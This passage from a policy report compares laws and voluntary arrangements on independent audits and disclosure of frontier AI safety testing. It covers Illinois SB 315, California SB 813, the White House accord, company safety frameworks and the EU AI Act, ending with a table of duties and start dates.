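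The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and doesn't have to rerun any tests. A developer could pass after following a weak test procedure exactly as its framework describes. However, those rules also ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking a claim that a model is below a danger threshold could reasonably ask for the harness, the budget and the results of any stronger runs. The law doesn't specify how far an auditor must investigate such a claim.

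The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may see evidence withheld from the officials who enforce the law. The report must describe the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. Unless the developer redacts that part, readers could learn whether the auditor looked at test records or only at policies.

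Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The law doesn't mention free services, such as the roughly $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to a news story reprinted in the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

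MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for most of the Illinois law, but the statute delays the framework duty until 2028. The transparency report has no separate start date, so that duty presumably also starts on 1 January 2027. The report's summaries cover assessments made under the framework, so it is unclear how much a report from 2027 must contain. A developer that already publishes a report for California will probably use the same one in Illinois.

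#### Voluntary audits in California and the White House accord

California adopted two laws on outside AI assessors in September 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It gives the state until 1 January 2028 to certify *independent verification organizations*, which will assess AI models and systems. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. The two laws may make it easier to find a credible auditor, but neither gives auditors a right of access to companies.

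The White House accord is also voluntary. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could inspect a private harness, but the accord is not legally enforceable, so nobody can use it to force a company to admit the auditor or publish the findings.

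### What the companies promise

California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, which makes companies' own policies more important than before. A regulator could enforce a precise promise to disclose a test's methods, but would have little to enforce if the company promised only to "consider" disclosure.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies lost many points on practices that at least one competitor had already promised.

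Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores reflect the assessors' judgment of written commitments, not conduct, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the assessment.

The table compares what three companies promise about disclosure in dated versions of their policies.

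| Policy | Methods and results | Redactions | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports that explain its conclusions | Allowed in the public version | External review of risk reports in some circumstances, with few or no redactions |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | For major releases, the scope of testing, the results and the reasons for release | Allowed where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety | Tests by third parties if OpenAI considers them warranted and they are available |
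| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, September 2025 | No general promise to publish methods. It aims to inform governments if a model reaches a danger threshold and poses a serious unmitigated risk | Subject to confidentiality and commercial concerns | May share information with other outside organizations |

None of these versions commits the company to releasing a harness or making replication possible for outsiders. OpenAI's promise to publish the "scope of testing" could mean a list of benchmarks without their settings. Anthropic's external reviews come closest to allowing replication, but a reviewer who reads an unredacted report still may not receive everything needed to repeat a test.

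Companies can also change their commitments. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI planned in August to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in. To judge whether a company kept a commitment, a reader needs the version in force when the company released the model. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and that missing change logs made this hard to detect. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by requiring large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change.

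### Does any law prescribe a harness record?

Gertler and colleagues claim that no enacted law requires the common harness record they propose. They base this on parts of the EU AI Act, SB 53, South Korea's AI Basic Act and Colorado's SB 26-189 on automated decisions. Article 11 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act require technical documentation for high-risk systems, including how the components fit together and how the developer tested the systems. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. But developers can describe the components in their own way, and many agents are not high-risk systems under the Act.

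Their main discussion leaves out three laws that could have contradicted the claim:

- *The EU's rules for general-purpose models.* Annex XI comes closest, because it covers both the evaluation methods and, where applicable, the software architecture. It doesn't list the harness version, prompts, tools or stopping rule as separate items, and it has no common format. The code of practice asks for more, but it isn't a law.
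- *New York's RAISE Act.* It requires the same kind of summaries as SB 53. The new office could add reporting rules later.
- *Illinois' SB 315.* It requires summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". But it doesn't specify the fields, so two developers could publish files that a program can read but not compare, and both could omit the harness.

The claim therefore holds for these laws too, but it is narrow, because a regulator can demand information about a harness even if no law prescribes a standard record. In the EU, the AI Office can already request this information. An outsider who suspects that a weak harness produced a reassuring safety result could send the office the public evidence and explain which missing setting might change the conclusion.

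The table lists the main duties and voluntary arrangements.

| Duty or arrangement | Recipient | Permitted redaction | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: documentation of evaluations | AI Office, on request | No general right to redact; officials must protect trade secrets | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code: full Model Report | AI Office | Only what national security law requires | August 2025, for signatories |
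| EU code: summary of the Model Report, where necessary | Public | Commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken safeguards | August 2025, for signatories |
| SB 53: framework and summaries of risk assessments | Public | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal requirements, with reasons | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53: summaries of risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | No separate rule; exempt from public records requests | 1 January 2026 |
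| RAISE Act: framework and summaries of risk assessments | Public | Same as SB 53 | 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act: summaries of risk from internal use | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No separate rule; exempt from public records requests | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315: machine-readable summaries of risk assessments | Public | Same as SB 53 | Apparently 1 January 2027; framework duty from 2028 |
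| SB 315: evidence for the annual audit | Independent auditor | Auditor sees unredacted versions of published material; the developer can restrict notes and copies | 1 January 2028 or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later |
| SB 315: audit report | Public, emergency management agency and attorney general | "Appropriate redactions" | Within 30 days of the developer receiving the report |
| SB 813: voluntary assessment | Certified verification organization | Depends on the assessment's terms | Law in force from 1 January 2027; certification due by 1 January 2028 |
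| White House accord: voluntary external audit | Auditor | No enforceable rule | Signed 29 September 2026 |
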